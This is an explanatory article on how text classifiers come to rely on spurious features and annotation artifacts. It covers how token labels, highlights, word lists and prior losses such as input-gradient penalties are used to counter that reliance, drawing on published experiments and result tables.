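# Using token labels and learned priors to stop text classifiers relying on spurious features

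## Spurious features, annotation artifacts and what a prior adds

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled, and training favours whatever predicts those labels. Sometimes a cue that is irrelevant to the task predicts them very well. If most reviews that mention a certain actor happen to be favourable, the classifier may come to rely on the actor's name and then misclassify negative reviews of that actor's next film.

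Several methods try to stop classifiers relying on spurious features by giving them more than labelled texts. Some use token labels, which mark individual words that should or should not count towards the decision. Others penalise the network when what happens inside it departs from a stated expectation. Both need some account of what is inside the network.

### How a text classifier reaches its answer

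Most classifiers in this research descend from BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that is tiny by 2026 standards. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer gives every token a new vector, called its hidden activation at that layer, which mixes in information from the other tokens. To do this, the layer computes a set of attention weights for each token, with one positive weight for every token in the text. The weights in each set add up to one and determine how much each token's vector contributes to the mixture. BERT puts an artificial classification token in front of the text and uses that token's last hidden activation to represent the whole text. Some models instead average the last activations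 of all tokens.

Call this summary vector z. A final layer, the classification head, turns z into one score r_j per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(r_j) / Σ_i exp(r_i)

Training changes the network's weights step by step to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Developers usually take a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, add a head, and continue training on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

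Researchers compute an attribution for each token, a number that estimates how much the token contributed to a prediction.

### Spurious features

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, illustrate the problem with four training reviews. Three are positive and praise a film's performances, one as excellent, one as strong and exquisite, and one as stunning. The fourth is negative and calls the movie horrible. A classifier trained on these reviews may label "lackluster performances" positive.

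A model far simpler than BERT reproduces the mistake. It has one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a score s, and gives "positive" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). All weights start at zero, so every review starts at 0.5. One training step of size 1 then raises a word's weight by 0.5 for each positive review that contains it and lowers it by 0.5 for each negative one. "Excellent" occurs once and gets 0.5, while "performances" occurs three times and gets 1.5. "Lackluster" never occurs and stays at zero, so the test phrase scores 1.5 and its probability of being positive is 0.82. The cue gets the largest weight because it occurs more often than any of the words that express the judgement, and none of the four labels is evidence against it.

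"Performances" is a spurious feature here, meaning a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link can fail on other data. "Excellent" also predicts the label, but it does so because its meaning is relevant to the task.

That line is harder to draw in general than the example suggests. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding spurious cues, defines them as any attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), a definition that also covers "excellent". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept that consequence, arguing that in tasks that require language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the argument to some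 combinations of words, because a model that can exploit single words can exploit those too. Eisenstein's position in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) is more useful for repairing a classifier. Almost every word correlates with the label in almost any dataset, so correlation alone cannot identify the harmful cases. Identifying them requires domain knowledge, which token labels and priors can supply.

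*UNMASK* distinguishes the cues present in the data from those a trained model uses, because the model may exploit only some of the available correlations. But a classifier can learn to rely on a cue that appears in few training examples. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews so that each name went with one sentiment. When a name appeared in 1% of the training data, the classifier got every test review wrong that contained the actor associated with the opposite sentiment. Even at 0.1%, the effect was marked.

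### Annotation artifacts and the hypothesis-only experiment

Some spurious features come from the world, such as a popular actor's name. Annotation artifacts come from the way annotators wrote or labelled the data. The best-known case is in natural language inference, where the classifier predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers were given a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per class.

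*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier, fastText, treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The task makes no sense without the premise, so a classifier that didn't use spurious features of the hypotheses should do no better than always predicting the most frequent class.

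| Test set | Most frequent class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The workers' habits explain the result. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" predict contradiction. To write something that might be true, workers added a purpose or a cause, so a phrase like "to catch a stick" after "a dog runs" predicts neutral. For entailed hypotheses, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. The worked example in the SNLI instructions contained "animals", "outdoors" and the stick, and probably primed the workers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in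 NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the word pair "nobody is" occurs only with contradiction.

A classifier's success using artifacts alone does not prove that good models rely on them, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. They then retrained three models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis. The strongest scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that gap may reflect examples that are difficult for any reader, but its size suggests that artifacts contributed substantially to the model's overall score of 86.5%.

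Annotation artifacts have become worse where language models have replaced crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three models from 2023, including GPT-4. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting the people in it into a pool, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its training set. The hypothesis-only test has become a general diagnostic. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the same idea to a fake-news corpus, using a classifier that sees only the metadata, and treats the classifier's success as a sign that the benchmark needs scrutiny.

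### Why more data from the same source does not help

Gardner and colleagues give a short derivation. Suppose that a word such as "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative texts if people wrote without habits. Now let the writer discard a proposed negative text containing the word with probability r. Of the proposals that contain it, the positive half all survive, and of the negative half a fraction 1 − r survives. The share of positive texts among those with the word is then

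p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5 this is 0.67. The value does not depend on the number of texts n, so a larger n only reduces the random scatter around 0.67, which makes the artifact easier to detect and to learn. The usual test statistic for a departure from one half, (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), is 3.3 for a hundred texts with the word and 33 for ten thousand.

Frequent words weakly associated with a class can thus matter as much as rare words with a strong association. In SNLI, "for" and "to" stand out most for the neutral class by this test. When Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a classifier fine-tuned on SNLI, the average probability of a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high test statistics for that class than for words with low ones.

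Filtering works little better. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a signal that the label is something else. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) conclude from many similar cases, mostly in image recognition, that data alone rarely determine the rule a network learns and cannot replace assumptions.

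### The prior loss

A prior is such an assumption, made explicit: a stated or learned expectation about what the classifier should use, imposed in addition to the labelled examples. Nearly every method of this kind minimises a sum of the form

total loss = classification loss + λ × prior loss

The prior loss grows as the classifier departs from the expectation, and λ sets the weight of this loss. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) called their versions of the classification loss and the prior loss "right answers" and "right reasons".

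They also explain why ordinary regularisation, which keeps all weights small, cannot do the same job, because it contains no information about which feature is the confound. In the example of the four reviews, if every word's weight has an equal squared penalty, of any strength, the optimal weight on "performances" equals the sum of the weights on "excellent", "exquisite" and "stunning", so the spurious cue still has more weight than any of those three words.

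We now penalise only the suspect word, using a prior loss of w² on its weight w and λ = 2. A classifier that used only "performances" would settle at w ≈ 0.32 and give the three positive reviews a probability of only 0.58. If it relies on the other words instead, whose weights are not penalised, it can fit all four reviews arbitrarily closely while w shrinks towards zero. Both solutions are consistent with the labels, but the prior favours the second. The prior contains no information about what "lackluster" means, however, so the test phrase now gets a probability near 0.5. To classify it correctly, the classifier needs other knowledge, such as what a pretrained language model already contains. The regulariser that Chew and colleagues propose works by preserving that knowledge.

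The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics. By Bayes' rule the probability of the weights θ given the data D is proportional to p(D | θ) × p(θ), where p(θ) is the prior, the plausibility of the weights before any data. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ). Its first term is the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set. The second matches λ × prior loss, up to a constant, if

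p(θ) ∝ exp(−λ × prior loss)

Minimising the total loss therefore finds the most probable weights under that prior. In the example, exp(−2w²) is a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1/(2λ) = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight of 1.5 that "performances" picked up earlier lies three standard deviations out and is, before any review comes in, 90 times less plausible than zero. (If the code averages the classification loss over n examples instead of summing it, as most does, the exponent becomes −nλ × prior loss, so the same λ expresses a much firmer belief on a larger dataset.)

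Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extend this interpretation from weights to attributions, describing their penalty as the logarithm of a prior distribution over possible attributions. The interpretation is helpful, but neither they nor Ross and colleagues chose λ to express a belief held in advance. Ross and colleagues chose it so that the two terms of the loss had similar sizes, and Erion and colleagues, in their image experiments, searched for a value that kept test accuracy close to the baseline. The penalty does resemble a prior in being soft. Deleting "performances" from every text amounts to an infinite λ, and Ross and colleagues preferred a finite penalty because people's marks can be wrong.

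The prior loss can act at several places in the network. A loss on attributions grows with the contribution that "performances" makes to the prediction. A loss on attention compares the attention weights with a reference pattern, often a rationale, which is the set of tokens that a person highlighted as the reason for the label. A loss on hidden activations can require each token's vector to encode whether the token matters, or limit how much information the vectors carry. The narrowest target is a single direction in activation space along which a nameable property varies, such as the mention of an actor. A person does not have to supply the expectation. *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (2019) trains a second model to predict how important each feature should be.

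### Three kinds of test

An in-domain test uses held-out texts from the same source as the training data. It measures how well the classifier does on such texts and how much a prior lowers that performance. It can't show whether the classifier relies on a spurious cue, because the cue works as well in the test set as it did in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons, in which each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network learned to use position, but a network that used shape or the number of white pixels would also have passed an in-domain test.

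An out-of-domain test uses data for the same task from another source. A fall in accuracy is a warning sign, and the fall is often large. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) cites losses of more than 20% for BERT. The fall does not identify its cause, since a new source also brings new topics and vocabulary. A good score can also mislead, because sources share artifacts. The hypothesis-only BERT that Proebsting and Poliak trained on SNLI never saw a premise, yet it scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the data from GPT-4. For question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked models by accuracy on various datasets and by independence of five known shortcuts. They then computed how well each accuracy ranking agreed with the independence ranking, where 1 means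 identical orders and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.70 for the in-domain test. It was more than 0.8 for one out-of-domain set, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two others.

In a flipped-cue test, the experimenter pairs the spurious feature with the opposite label. A classifier that ignores the cue keeps its accuracy, while one that follows it can fall below chance, which the difficulty of the task would hardly explain. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, took film descriptions from two genres and inserted tokens that usually agreed with the label. A classifier with standard training scored 81.2% in-domain and 14.7% with the cue flipped, where guessing would give 50%. They trained only a linear layer on a fixed, compressed BERT, so the size of the drop may not carry over to full fine-tuning. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), a fully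 fine-tuned BERT also lost more than ten points for every type of shortcut.

A milder test only breaks the link between cue and label, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the cue then falls towards chance. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, appended the letter "c" to every entailed hypothesis in an artificial dataset. Their baseline relied only on the "c" and failed once the letter was removed. Chew and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that "book" occurred only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. Their classifier scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same bias and 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing either word. A model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on those ordinary reviews, so the texts were not hard to classify.

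Results from flipped and unflipped texts need to be reported separately. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews. The standard classifier scored 75.9% on untouched reviews, 87.0% when the name agreed with the sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. A rival training method that penalises unstable cues reduced the drop caused by a misleading name from 18.5 points to 4.5, but the standard classifier still scored higher on all the test reviews pooled together, at 73.9% against 70.4%. A flipped-cue test also covers only the cue the tester chose to flip, and a classifier that passes it may now rely on a different one.

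## Where token labels come from and how many are needed

Most token labels are highlights, which are the words people mark as justifying a text's label. Developers can also take token labels from existing word lists, search a dataset automatically for suspicious cues, or ask a language model to do the highlighting. These sources differ in cost, accuracy and what their labels mean. A token label can mark a token to use or a token to ignore, but highlights only mark tokens to use.

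### Why "use this" does not imply "ignore the rest"

Suppose that "movie" occurs only in negative training texts, as in the Amazon reviews that Chew and colleagues filtered. Given the negative review "This movie is slow and tedious", an annotator highlights only "tedious", because one word is enough to justify the label.

Two classifiers label the review correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, classifier A has an attribution of 0.9 on "tedious", 0.6 on "slow" and zero on the other words. Classifier B has 0.9 on "tedious" and 0.6 on "movie". Training should prefer A because B relies on "movie". A simple prior loss sets a target of 1 for each "use" token and 0 for each "ignore" token, then averages the distance between attribution and target over all marked tokens.

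| Marks on the sentence | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Use "tedious", ignore everything else | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Use "tedious" and "slow", ignore everything else | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Use "tedious", no other marks | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ignore "movie", no other marks | 0 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the loss penalizes A for using "slow" exactly as much as it penalizes B for using "movie". Treating unhighlighted words as irrelevant works only if the annotator has marked everything that matters, as in the second row. If unhighlighted words are not assumed to be irrelevant, the loss no longer penalizes A for using "slow", but it also no longer penalizes B for using "movie". The last row requires a kind of mark that highlighting does not provide.

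Many methods still assume that every unhighlighted token is unimportant. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which compares ways to train on token labels, makes this assumption too. But one of the losses it tests only requires highlighted tokens to have higher attributions than the others. Both A and B already meet this requirement.

### Highlights from annotators

Training text classifiers with highlights goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of them marked 1,800 film reviews, highlighting an average of 8.55 passages in each. They asked annotators to mark enough passages to support the label convincingly, but told them they didn't need to mark everything and could skim the plot summary, so the highlights were incomplete by design.

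Their training method allowed for this. They used a support vector machine, here a linear classifier that scores a review as w · x, where x records which words occur and w holds the weights. For each highlighted passage they made a copy v of the review without that passage, and asked the classifier to be less sure about the copy:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

Here y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the required difference in confidence. Any word that occurs in both versions cancels out of the subtraction. The constraint therefore raises the influence of highlighted words, while the ordinary training loss determines the influence of the rest. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, or about a third fewer errors. The test was in-domain, so it doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on spurious features.

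Zaidan and colleagues also had four people highlight the same reviews. Any two of them agreed on the class of 92% to 97% of the reviews, but much less on what to highlight. The most sparing annotator averaged 5.0 highlights per review and the most thorough averaged 11.4. The thorough annotator's highlights overlapped with 80% of the sparing annotator's, while the sparing annotator's overlapped with only 40% of the thorough one's.

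Most of the disagreement was about how much to mark. Of the sparing annotator's highlights, 91% had support from at least one other person, so a highlight is fairly good evidence that a passage matters, but a missing highlight is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Four of the passages that one annotator marked as reasons for a positive label overlapped with passages that another had marked as reasons for a negative one, including one about a film that "all comes together" despite "numerous flaws". In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) responded by building a statistical model of how a given annotator chooses what to highlight, which in principle lets a classifier account for a sparing annotator's habits.

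Later datasets made highlights available for other tasks. e-SNLI adds them to the premise and hypothesis pairs of SNLI, and HateXplain includes them for social media posts. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has sentiment ratings for individual phrases in film reviews, and researchers can derive token labels from these ratings. Agreement between annotators varies with the task. One measure of it is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for highlights on SST sentences and 0.64 for highlights on sentences with grammatical errors. For HateXplain, it cites a published value of 0.46 without specifying whether this is for the highlights or the choice of class.

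Highlighting roughly doubles the annotation time. In the 2007 study, three of the four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to give a class and highlights as to give only a class, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. In a study with 178 crowd workers, Joshi and colleagues measured 141 seconds per sentence for a class alone and 263 seconds for a class with highlights.

### Word lists

A word list takes far less work, because one list covers every text in the dataset. For sentiment, Joshi and colleagues used two existing lexicons of sentiment words, AFINN and SenticNet. They treated words on the lists as important and all others as unimportant. Developers can also list words that a classifier should ignore, such as names of religions or ethnic groups for a toxicity classifier.

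A list takes no account of context, so "flaws" would get the same mark in the favourable review quoted above as in a hostile one. A list of words to ignore also requires the developer to know the spurious cues in advance.

### Finding the cues automatically

The method in *UNMASK* finds such cues with language models and statistical tests. For the inference dataset MultiNLI, the procedure ran as follows.

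1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposed cues. It wrote each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description of the cue, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. After the removal of duplicates, 172 cues remained.
3. A statistical test looked for cues that occurred unusually often with one label, and a repeat on held-out examples removed flukes. The ten highest-scoring cues went forward.
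4. The next check used texts in which the cue was present but the correct label was a different one. If the classifier predicted the cue's usual label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, the cue stayed in.
5. GPT-4o then edited texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the cue's usual label fell significantly, and by more than three percentage points on average, the cue counted as one that the classifier used.

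By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained model of similar design, used six. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 15 points. Negation words in the hypothesis, an artifact Gururangan and colleagues had reported, had an effect of 7.9 points.

The only cue that failed for both models was a premise with a word like "always" followed by a hypothesis with a word like "never". It had the strongest statistical association of all ten cues, and *UNMASK* presents its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. That evidence is weak, because removing the cue still lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, and the test had only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation.

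Retraining with the cues improved accuracy on two datasets. On HANS, a test set built to mislead models that predict entailment from shared words, the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, the researchers computed accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. Accuracy on the worst of these 16 sets rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. A published worst-set result using hand-labelled groups was 70.1%. Using the language models for the inference dataset cost less than $10.

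These experiments used the cues to rebalance the training data, and not all of the cues can be turned into token labels. Shared words and hypothesis length are properties of a whole text, not of any single token. Lists of words would be easy to convert, but someone should check them first. The cues found in CivilComments included six groups of identity terms, which a classifier should ignore, but also the insults "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect of all, at 67 points for BERT. A comment can be toxic without these insults, but they are still evidence of toxicity, and a classifier trained to ignore them would be worse at its task. Simple word statistics are an even worse source of "ignore" labels, because the ten words most strongly associated with a label in CivilComments were all insults.

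In film reviews, the statistical stage also picked out sentiment words such as "terrible", and the editing stage rejected every one it could test. *UNMASK* says this is because sentiment words express what the task measures. A simpler explanation is that the edit has to keep the review negative, so whatever remains or replaces "terrible" will also be negative. The prediction will therefore barely change, even if the classifier relied on the word.

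### Highlights written by language models

Mihaila needed highlights to train a small network that predicts, from BERT's attention weights, which tokens a person would mark. Two of the three datasets had none, so Mihaila used a language model to produce them, choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) after comparing four models' highlights with the human ones in HateXplain. Mihaila used thirty human-annotated examples per task to refine the prompts, then annotated the training data with the best of seven versions and discarded any text the model misclassified.

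With the chosen prompt, Claude's labels had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77 against human highlights on SST sentences. For grammatical errors, which are easier to locate, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.92. These scores may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since Mihaila picked the prompt that did best.

An extra "use" label may fall on a spurious cue and encourage the classifier to rely on it, whereas a missing one causes problems only if training treats unmarked tokens as irrelevant. Claude's highlights on SST include extra tokens and also miss some that should be marked.

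The agreement figures for the test data, such as 0.84 for sentiment, could be too high. The main text of *Learning to Explain* describes two people annotating the test sentences independently, but its appendix describes them as verifying highlights produced by the language model. Two people who start from the same highlights will agree more often than two who start from a blank page. Newer models may well produce better highlights, but a developer would still need human highlights made from scratch to find out.

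### Full highlights, partial highlights and word lists compared

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird, a relative of BERT that accepts longer texts, on short film reviews from SST. They added a prior loss that compares the model's attributions with the token labels. The out-of-domain tests used Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and some of the long film reviews from the 2007 study. They also used reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse the sentiment. The last column below shows the percentage of cases in which the classifier got both the original review and its edited versions right. All figures are averages of three training runs.

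| Token labels used in training | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Original and edits both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Highlights on all texts | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| Highlights on 5%, random | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| Highlights on 5%, selected | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 81.6 |
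| Highlights on 15%, random | 94.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 | 76.2 |
| Highlights on 15%, selected | 94.3 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 80.9 |
| Highlights on 50%, random | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 72.6 |
| Highlights on 50%, selected | 93.2 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 77.1 |

Highlights made almost no difference in-domain but helped out-of-domain, and word lists did about as well as highlighting every training text. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the lists contain general knowledge about sentiment words, while highlights on SST are partly specific to that dataset.

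For the "selected" rows, they first trained a classifier without token labels, then chose the texts in which even the most important tokens had low attributions. Highlighting 5% of the texts this way worked as well as highlighting all of them. But highlighting 15% or 50% worked less well than 5%, which is hard to explain if the highlights caused the improvement. Chance probably plays a large part. Without token labels, accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs, which is larger than the 5.7-point gain from full highlights. With full highlights, the standard deviation was 1.3 points. The more reliable benefit may be that fewer training runs go badly wrong.

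The form of the prior loss mattered more than the source of the labels. The results above come from a loss that averages the absolute distance between attribution and target. When Joshi and colleagues used a less strict loss that only compares rankings, accuracy fell to 88.0% on Yelp and 84.5% on the long film reviews, which is worse than with no token labels. For natural language inference, the ranking loss worked best. It raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) of a model trained on e-SNLI from 46.2 to 55.3 on MultiNLI. However, the model did not get both the original pair and its altered versions right any more often (16.2% compared with 16.8%).

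Labels that take less work to produce gave less encouraging results on a set of artificial test sentences, designed to check abilities such as handling negation and typing errors. Full highlights reduced the average failure rate, but only one of the six word-list variants did, and none of the classifiers with highlights on only part of the data did.

Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, Joshi and colleagues used the time measurements to compare highlighting those sentences with labelling new ones. They found that 30 minutes of highlighting, enough for 16 sentences, improved out-of-domain accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

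The results on edited reviews suggest that half an hour of highlighting matched a day of labelling only because neither had a noticeable effect. The score was 71.8% with no extra annotation, 72.2% after the highlighting and 71.6% after the labelling. After 48 hours, new labels had raised the score to 77.1% and highlights to only 73.4%. Highlighting is also limited to the original 1,000 sentences, which take about 31 hours at 110 seconds each.

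### Sentiment and inference

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, also studied why a few highlights should be enough for sentiment. They used different training methods and found a clear contrast between sentiment and inference. They trained on 1,200 of the reviews from the 2007 study for sentiment, and on 6,318 e-SNLI pairs labelled as entailment or contradiction for inference.

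They used highlights in two ways. In joint training, the network learns to predict the highlights alongside the label. In extraction, one model picks the tokens a person would probably highlight, and another classifies the text from those tokens alone. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, averaged over five runs. ELECTRA is another pretrained model from the BERT era.

| Test | BERT, no highlights | BERT, joint | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, no highlights | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extraction |
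|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, in-domain | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference, in-domain | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in its training data | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

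For sentiment, extraction produced large gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews, up to 15.7 points, but did slightly worse on tweets. For inference, neither method helped on MultiNLI, and both made ELECTRA's results worse. In joint training for sentiment, highlighting a quarter of the reviews worked about as well as highlighting all of them. ELECTRA reached 84.5% on Yelp with a quarter highlighted and 84.6% with all of them. With a quarter highlighted, BERT gained 7.2 points on Amazon but almost nothing on Yelp.

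Katakkar and colleagues offer an explanation based on vocabulary. Annotators highlighted 21% of all distinct words at least once in the film reviews, compared with 80% in the inference data. A word like "tedious" expresses a negative judgement in most reviews, so a classifier that learns to rely on it from one highlight can use it in other reviews. Whether "dog" matters in an inference pair depends on the other sentence, so a highlight in one pair is little help with the next. This would also explain why word lists work for sentiment. A list of "entailment words" would probably contain little besides annotation artifacts.

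The inference highlights may even strengthen an artifact. Katakkar and colleagues measured how many words the premise and hypothesis shared, as a fraction of all the distinct words in the pair. This overlap was 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction in the full sentences, but 0.30 and 0.09 in the highlighted words alone. Shared words are therefore more strongly associated with entailment for a classifier that concentrates on the highlights, and HANS was built to expose reliance on this cue.

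Highlights can evidently help with inference under some conditions, but much less dependably than with sentiment. Joshi and colleagues reported a gain on MultiNLI, though they used a different loss, acting on attributions, and started from a much weaker baseline. Training attention weights on highlights has also improved inference in some experiments.

### Edited examples as an alternative

Annotators can also show which words matter by editing a text as little as possible to change its label. For example, they might change the negative review "This movie is slow and tedious" to the positive "This movie is brisk and gripping". Researchers then train classifiers on both versions, which together are called counterfactually augmented data.

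An edited pair supplies both kinds of token label at once. In the one-weight-per-word model from the example with four film reviews, the first training step lowers the weight of "movie" by 0.5 because of the negative version and raises it by 0.5 because of the positive one. These changes cancel for every word the editor left alone, so nobody has to suspect "movie" beforehand, while the weights of "tedious" and "gripping" move in opposite directions. Unlike an annotator who highlights words, the editor doesn't need to find every relevant word, but must change enough of them to reverse the label.

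There is little evidence on whether highlights or edited texts work better as training data. Katakkar and colleagues trained classifiers with highlights but used edited texts only for testing. On edited film reviews, joint training with highlights raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.6% for BERT and from 91.6% to 93.7% for ELECTRA. On inference pairs with an edited premise, it raised BERT's F1 from 62.9 to 66.6 but lowered ELECTRA's from 80.8 to 78.0. They compare their disappointing inference results to those of Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), who found that adding edited examples to SNLI training data did not improve generalisation either.

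## Penalising attributions to chosen tokens

Attributions measure how much a classifier relies on a word. If a developer has marked a word such as "movie" as one to ignore, a prior loss can push its attributions towards zero or another target during training. The attribution method that the loss acts on is called the guided attribution. This method determines which kinds of reliance the loss can detect and how long training takes.

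### The input-gradient penalty

The simplest guided attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Ross and colleagues set A_nd to 1 if input d should not matter in example n, and to 0 otherwise. Writing ŷ_nk for the probability that the classifier gives to class k, their penalty is

prior loss = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

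The penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant inputs but does not enlarge those of relevant ones. Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be, and they are often small when the classifier is confident.

Taking the logarithm solves part of this problem. With two classes, let ŷ be the probability of "positive" and r the score behind it, so that ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The gradient of ŷ is ŷ(1 − ŷ) × ∂r/∂x, while the gradient of the summed logarithms is (1 − 2ŷ) × ∂r/∂x. At ŷ = 0.99 the first factor is 0.01 and the second is −0.98, so a penalty on the logarithms still works on confident predictions. But at ŷ = 0.5 the second factor is zero, so there is no penalty when the cue exactly offsets the other words in a text, however strongly the cue affects the score.

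Developers usually choose a setting like λ by the classifier's accuracy on validation data. Ross and colleagues advise against this because the validation data contain the same cue, so a classifier that uses it scores better. Instead, they increase λ until the two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ reduced the classifier to guessing.

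Their main test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. They also trained a text classifier, but only to inspect its attributions and look for alternative decision rules.

### Why a zero gradient does not prove that a token is unused

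Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal counterexample, a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing the input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A penalty on the gradient at x = 2 would therefore be zero and have no corrective effect. Training could even reduce the penalty by moving examples onto such flat stretches, without changing the cue's effect on the output.

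Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested the gradient penalty on text. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two names at random in each test review. They fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the gradients at the embeddings of known spurious words.

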